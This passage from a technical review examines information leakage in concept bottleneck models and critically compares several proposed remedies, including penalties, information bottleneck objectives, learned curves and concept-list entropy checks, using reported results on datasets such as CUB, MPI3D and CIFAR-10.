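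They also suggest using the score to measure how much a model relies on its side channel, but the score can't show this. If the concepts are complete and the label predictor ignores them in favour of units that encode the species, C is still 1, because the extra network can work out those units from the concepts. Debot and Marra's SIS does detect this reliance, and their penalty trains models to depend less on the side channel. L_int and the monotonic loss instead train models to respond well to corrections.

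### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues leave the scores continuous and add a term to the usual loss:

loss = label loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ ½(z_j − t_j)²

Here z_j is the value the network computes for concept j, and the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. The label loss rewards accuracy, the concept loss trains each z_j to predict its concept, and the new term pulls z_j towards the same point for all images with the same label for concept j. The model also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each z_j.

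In the cats and dogs example, the "fur" and "tail" logits were 3.18 and 2.75 for one species and the reverse for the other. With the noise added, comparing them identifies the species only 62% of the time. Reaching 99% would require a gap of 3.3 between the two values, which the penalty discourages because it grows with the square of each value's distance from 3. Correcting a concept is simple in this model, because the user sets its value to 3 or −3, and the label predictor was trained on those values.

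The team tested the penalty by withholding information that the label depends on. In MPI3D, a set of artificial scenes, the label is an object's shape, which depends on the named concepts and on a horizontal position that isn't one of them. The first two columns of figures show how much the concept values reduce uncertainty about the withheld information when the true concepts are already known.

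| Dataset | Withheld information, ordinary CBM | With strongest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | With strongest penalty | Hard, chained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

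On the artificial scenes, the penalty removed the withheld information completely, and accuracy fell to about the level of the chained hard model. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably see this drop as a sign of success, since the remaining concepts predict the shape poorly. On photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and removed much less of the withheld information, with almost none removed on CIFAR-10.

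The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. The new term is at least γ times the extra information, measured in the same units as the label loss. Hiding information about the label therefore raises the penalty by more than it lowers the label loss if γ is above 1, but can still reduce the total loss if γ is below 1. The team used values of γ from 1 to 5 on the artificial scenes and no more than 0.5 on photographs. They instead suggest that the variety of the images and the capacity of the network explain the difference.

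Their measure is also a less reliable guide to faithful use than it looks. On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty cut the withheld information to 2.5%, yet the model still labelled every picture correctly. It could do this by encoding the shape itself, which requires little information about the withheld wall and floor colours. Conversely, the chained hard model scores 28.2% on MPI3D because the measure uses its internal values before they become yes-or-no answers, although its 24.2% accuracy suggests that the label predictor gets nothing from those values. The measure is also close to the quantity that the penalty minimises, so the intervention results are better independent evidence. Corrections sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs on CIFAR-10 and CUB, while models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most.

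*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* has a similar name for its method but a different objective, which training maximises:

I(F; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β I(X; Ĉ)

F is the network's internal features, Ĉ the concept scores, Y the label and X the input. In practice, the first two terms become the usual concept and label losses. The last term penalises all information the scores carry about the input, including the information they need to carry about their own concepts.

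This penalty does little to discourage leakage that helps predict the label. In the cats and dogs example, encoding the species lowers the label loss by 0.693 and raises the penalty by β × 0.693. At the paper's setting of β = 0.5, encoding the species still lowers the total loss by 0.347. The penalty discourages information that helps predict neither the concepts nor the label.

The team added two versions of the penalty to six kinds of CBM. Accuracy on CUB rose in every case, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. The change ranged from −1.3 to +0.3 points on AwA2 and from −0.2 to +6.3 points on Farhadi and colleagues' object photographs. OIS, one of the paper's two leakage measures, fell from 4.7% to 2.0% for the soft joint model on CUB. But neither OIS nor the other measure, NIS, can show whether the scores still encode the species.

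It's doubtful that the penalty works as intended. In the soft joint model, I(X; Ĉ), the quantity it penalises, went up. The team attributes this to ordinary CBMs compressing too much and discarding useful features. Yet the strength of the penalty hardly mattered. In one version, accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.4% and 72.9% as β went from 0.1 to 0.9. The new models also add random noise to the concept scores, which may account for part of the gain. A run with the noise but no penalty would settle this.

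The intervention results are also hard to interpret. Averaged over the number of concept groups corrected, accuracy on CUB was 54.4% for the ordinary soft joint model and up to 65.6% with the penalty. The accuracies reported without any correction were higher, at 70.8% and about 72.7%, which doesn't fit the steady improvement the team describes.

### Making the label predictor more flexible

When the label predictor is too simple, training can distort the concept predictor's scores, as in the hall lamp example. Moreau and colleagues address both this cause of leakage and leakage itself in models that classify images and text. They compute their leakage loss by removing the lower limit of zero from CTL, the measure of extra information about the label, and squaring the result.

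To make this usable for gradient descent, they estimate the distribution of each concept's scores with smooth curves instead of bins. Squaring the difference penalises scores that carry too little information about the label as well as those that carry too much. The loss's weight starts at zero and grows during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

They also replace the linear label predictor with a single-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network. A linear layer multiplies each concept score by a weight, whereas this network passes each score through its own learned curve and adds the results. A person can plot the curves and see, for example, that "athletic performance" counts towards "sport" only up to a point. But a yes-or-no concept uses only two points on its curve, and a straight line can pass through both. Since the network only adds the results, it can do no more with such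 concepts than a linear layer can, and it still cannot represent the hall lamp.

The table shows results for the smaller of two networks. The news task was to sort articles with pictures into four categories using 195 concepts.

| Model | News accuracy | News CTL | Bird accuracy | Bird CTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No concepts | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
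| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| Moreau and colleagues' model | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On news, the new model lost less than a point of accuracy and had far less measured leakage than the label-free CBM. On birds, it was more accurate than the other CBMs but still 12 points below the network without concepts. With the larger network, the independent CBM leaked less on birds than the new model (0.025 against 0.045) and had a much smaller concept error. The bird task is also unusual because it has only 15 species and the team generated each bird's text description from its recorded attributes, so the input already states many of the concepts.

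In separate tests on news, the leakage loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. The learned curves halved the concept error and cut CTL from 0.208 to 0.145, with almost no change in accuracy. The drop in CTL from the curves is better evidence of reduced leakage, because the leakage loss trains the model on CTL directly. When the team added both the loss and the curves to two existing CBMs, it again judged leakage only by CTL, so the reductions of 46% to 97% mainly show that training lowered the measure it targeted.

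Total leakage can also be high when the average CTL is low. If each of the 195 news concepts leaks 0.5% of the label's information, and none repeats what another leaks, together they could supply up to 97.5% of it. Debole and colleagues found that averages can hide how leakage is spread across concepts. On CelebA, two models had leakage scores of 41% and 42%, but one leaked a little through every concept and the other mainly through a few, such as "big lips" and "bald".

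The intervention test on news is more convincing, because the loss did not train the model for it. Moreau and colleagues' model was the only one that kept improving as they corrected more concepts. The independent CBM improved at first and then declined slightly. The "true" values in this test were similarity scores from other AI models, and the same scores had served as training targets, so the result gives little evidence of how people's corrections would work.

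### Making the choice of concepts matter

Post-hoc and label-free models fail in a different way, since random concepts can work almost as well in them as real ones. Tapli and colleagues propose checking a concept list before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept name fits an image, and a softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is then averaged over images. This average is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, 4.61, if all 100 fit equally well.

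With the vision-language model SAIL, relevant concepts for ImageNet100 had an entropy of 3.66 and terms from Roman law had 4.50, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 and 90 concepts respectively. With CLIP, the two entropies were almost identical, at 4.479 and 4.480. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every vision-language model, but their results show that even the ranking can be wrong. On CUB with CLIP, Roman law terms had a lower entropy (4.422) than the birds' real attributes (4.456).

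They also used the measure to prune a list of concepts that was three-quarters bird attributes and one-quarter random strings. Only 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings. Removing concepts at random gave 13.7%, oddly far below the expected 25%, so the test only weakly supports the measure.

The non-linear concept layer described earlier lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by almost 6 points. To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, which trains the label predictor to match the outputs of a linear classifier that uses the image features directly. This raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.56%, still below the linear classifier's 91.30%. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, distillation raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with 47.33% for the linear classifier.

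Distillation shouldn't add new information to the scores, since the concept layer is already trained at that point. It can still train the label predictor to use any information the scores leak, and Tapli and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Other designs restrict how many concepts can contribute to each decision, as the limit on effective concepts does. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the decision as a tree with separate concepts at each branching point. With random concepts, the tree reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than a flat CBM with the same number of concepts but far above the 10% expected from guessing. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes its concepts from the internal features of a trained network and limits how many contribute to each prediction. It reports that models built on random words still do much better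 than chance under such a limit.

### What the remedies assume

| Method | Concept labels used | With an incomplete list | Change in label accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Havasi and colleagues: chained hard concepts | True yes-or-no values | Loses accuracy unless the side channel is on | −1.0 point on CUB against the best soft model |
| Almudévar and colleagues: penalty on extra information | True values | Loses accuracy if the penalty is strong | −4.1 to +0.7 points on CUB, −75 on MPI3D at the strongest setting |
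| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*: penalty on all input information | True values | Can keep leakage that helps predict the label | +0.4 to +4.7 points on CUB |
| Moreau and colleagues: leakage loss and learned curves | Mostly scores from AI models | Penalises each concept's leakage, so accuracy can fall | −0.8 points on news against a network without concepts |
| Tapli and colleagues: non-linear layer and distillation | Scores from AI models | No separate remedy | −2.4 points on ImageNet100 against a linear CBM |

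Only Havasi and colleagues give information that the concepts leave out a separate place in the model. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an extra unit for it in future. Without such a place, a method that really removes leakage must lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, so an unexpected gain in accuracy is a reason to check what else changed.

Unreliable labels are a more awkward problem, because most of these methods use the recorded values to define what a score may contain. If every crow has the label "black wings", Almudévar and colleagues' penalty pushes the score towards 3 even in photographs that hide the wings, where the model can reach that score only by recognising the species. Per-image labels would help, but they contain annotators' mistakes.

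Many datasets have no human concept labels. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) argues that existing remedies for leakage mostly don't apply to them. Its label predictor separates the contributions of the concepts and drops a score that merely repeats another, which doesn't require concept labels. This addresses leakage between concepts, but it can't verify that a remaining score measures the concept it is named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that leakage and inaccurate concepts can occur separately. In their tests, a well-trained concept layer could still leak to its label predictor, and a model with no measured leakage could have badly wrong concepts.

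The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the same model scores differently in different papers. On CUB, the chained hard model scored 81.7% in Havasi and colleagues' tests, 76.1% in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, and 75.5% in Almudévar and colleagues' tests, which used fewer concepts. Longer training alone can also raise accuracy more than a remedy does. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, ten times as many passes through the data raised the soft joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, more than four times the gain from the penalty.

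Changing the backbone, the network that supplies the image features, can affect accuracy even more. Tapli and colleagues report 92.5% on CIFAR-100, against a published 65.1% for the label-free CBM, but their model used a much newer backbone. On ImageNet100, switching from ResNet-50 to that backbone raised their model's accuracy from 89.2% to 95.8% with no other change.
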